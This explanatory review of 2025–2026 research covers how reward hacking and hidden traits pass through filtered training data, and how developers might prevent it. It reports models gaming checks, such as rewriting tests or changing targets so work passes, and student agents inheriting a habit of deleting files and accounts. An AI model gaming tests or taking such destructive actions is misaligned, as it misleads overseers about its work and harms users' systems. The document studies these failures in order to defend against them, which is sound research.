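In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a filter misses a few bad examples. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can write a correct formula, but it can also change the target to a number it can reach or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the researchers used only for measurement, is 1 if the formula solves the original problem.

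OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were exploits.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. Fine-tuning on the filtered solutions beforehand made others vulnerable. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the test more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Exploits were very rare in every model at the start of reinforcement learning, so a check at that point would probably have missed the problem.

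The fine-tuning examples probably gave reinforcement learning more exploits to reinforce. If a policy cheated in 1.2% of its answers, about 9% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one exploit. The examples may also have taught the models how to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone and always changed the target. But these are different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

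The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, the fine-tuning set had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time in all three cases, even with only 100 exploits. Nearly twice as many exploits had not taught it to cheat when they were mixed into the larger set, which also contained far more examples of solving the problems properly.

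Filtering on the true outcome worked best. Khalifa and colleagues removed every exploit from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the same faulty reward. Exploitation stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Remedies applied during reinforcement learning also kept exploitation below 20%, but some made the model worse at the task. A strict instruction not to touch the test drove the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 0.40. Penalising detected exploits let the true reward recover and required only a program that checked the files for changes.

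The clean filter relied on an exact check of the original problem, which is easy for arithmetic but not for most tasks. Clean data also can't guarantee safety, since two of the eight models learned to cheat without seeing any examples of cheating.

### Correct answers written under a bad prompt

Even a filter that catches every exploit can let through the reasoning that leads to exploits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) used programming problems whose prompts included the test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong case. They told GPT-4o mini to pass the tests even if that meant adding such exceptions, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

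The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a model judge to remove any remaining exploits. They caught two or three more by hand. The final dataset had only 146 examples, all with honest solutions. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o mini cheated less than before if the instruction that encouraged cheating was kept in the training data, but significantly more if it was removed, even though the answers were identical and the test problems came from the same source.

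The reasoning in the examples is the most likely cause. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Suppose a model normally thinks about the tests in 20% of its answers and cheats in 40% of those, so that it cheats in 8% of all answers. If training makes it think about the tests in 50% of its answers, it will cheat more often overall unless it cheats in 16% or less of those. Training on honest endings makes it less likely to cheat when it thinks about the tests, but the reduction may not be large enough.

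This would also explain why the same data affected other models differently. The data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often and so had less to learn from the reasoning and more from the honest answers. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The effect therefore can't depend entirely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o mini could pick up, although such a signal may have added to the effect in that model.

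The clearest test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers that this would be valuable but had not done it. Another reader suggested that the filter had favoured problems that are hard to cheat on, where the closest an answer can come to cheating is to talk about the tests. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias but does not rule it out. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* noted that filtering makes the training answers differ from those at test time, even when the problems are alike.

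The researchers report that training on honest answers without the instruction led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on exploits. But the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to, which makes the comparison less striking. The researchers also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

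In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every output that contains anything but numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a student on the remaining outputs without giving it the instruction about cats, and the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

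The main theoretical explanation depends on the two models having the same starting parameters. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it, Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\delta$. This changes its outputs by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student starts from the same parameters and reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step points along $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

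$$\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strongly the trait will show in the student's behaviour.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a shared starting point matters. They used number sequences to pass animal preferences between versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in those cases.

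| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary use.

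The signal was also partly visible in the data as a whole. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher started its lists with each number, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A filter that checks one list at a time would pass them all, because the pattern appears only across thousands of lists.

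### When a second filter changes nothing

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a dangerous habit instead of a harmless preference for animals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks such as listing records. A keyword filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove" or "clean". They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action.

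They also trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks as the biased teacher, but with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. In a second test, the models could look things up before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated system.

| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
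|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the single-plan result did not come from the teacher's habit. Fine-tuning on short plans taught the students to commit to an action immediately, and that action was sometimes destructive. This effect mostly disappeared when the models could investigate before acting, but the biased teacher's student still chose a destructive first action 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action control did.

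Dang and colleagues repeated this process three times and then added a second filter, a language model told to flag any plan that even hinted at getting rid of something. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate of destructive first actions rose from 35.5% to 41.8%.

That rise is not evidence that the second filter did harm. The three students had rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and the filter removed only one plan, from the second student's data. Retraining that student without the plan raised its rate to 27.8%, which accounts for the entire increase. Because the filter removed so little, the experiment gives little information about what removing more would do. A change of 19 points after deleting one example also shows how unstable the effect is.

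Every plan that passed the first filter was safe, but the pattern of which tasks remained may still have carried information. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the plans in the three runs, compared with at most 3 of 400 in either control, and the runs that lost more plans produced more destructive students. However, a teacher with a stronger habit would also lose more plans and could influence its student more by another route. Larger Qwen models passed on the habit even when the filter kept most of their data, so heavy filtering can't be the only cause.

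### How fragile the transfer is

Many traits do not transfer, or transfer only under particular settings. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make to the model. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

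The system prompt also mattered. At rank 32, a student trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When tested without a system prompt, it mentioned them in only 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings and context. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all of Pythia's parameters, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

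Conditional habits may be harder to pass on. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students did not inherit the habit. That teacher's habit was weaker, so the result may not apply to stronger conditional habits.

### Changing the training instead of the filter

If a filter can't see what carries a trait, developers can limit how far the student moves. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose liminal training, which adds a penalty to the ordinary imitation loss:

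$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imitation}} + \lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

In liminal training, the weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The researchers trained five models on correct mathematics solutions written by teacher models that favored particular animals. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points and mathematics accuracy by 23.0 points. Liminal training reduced these gains to 0.85 and 22.2 points. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

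The loss in performance varied, however. Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less in mathematics with liminal training than without it. A penalty applied late in training was less effective at preventing transfer, perhaps because the student had already acquired the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably make broader misalignment transfer in their models, so they could not test whether the method prevents it.

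Developers can also look for the trait in the student's parameters. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher. They assume that a trait changes the parameters in much the same way each time, while the changes from useful skills vary with the task. Their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance, accounting for correlations between directions. A trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 1.25.

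Amplifying the highest-scoring direction made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait without anyone specifying it in advance. Removing the right amount of that direction suppressed the preference with little effect on task performance. However, the method always returns some direction, so developers must still check whether it represents a trait. Egan and colleagues tested the method on only one model and only for animal preferences.

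When developers know which instruction produced an unwanted habit, they can leave that instruction in the training prompts. In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, doing so turned an increase in cheating into a decrease. Inoculation prompting uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues told two models about a loophole during training, the models exploited it nearly every time, then almost stopped once the instruction was removed. However, the method temporarily reduced how often one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved the problems properly.

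A teacher without the habit is a better source of data, but developers may not know that a teacher has it. Using a teacher from a different model family than the student offers some protection. When Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen students on the Llama teacher's filtered plans, the students' rate of destructive first actions rose by an average of 9.3 points, compared with 34.3 points for the Llama student. Even so, two of the three chose a destructive action more than twice as often as the original Qwen model.
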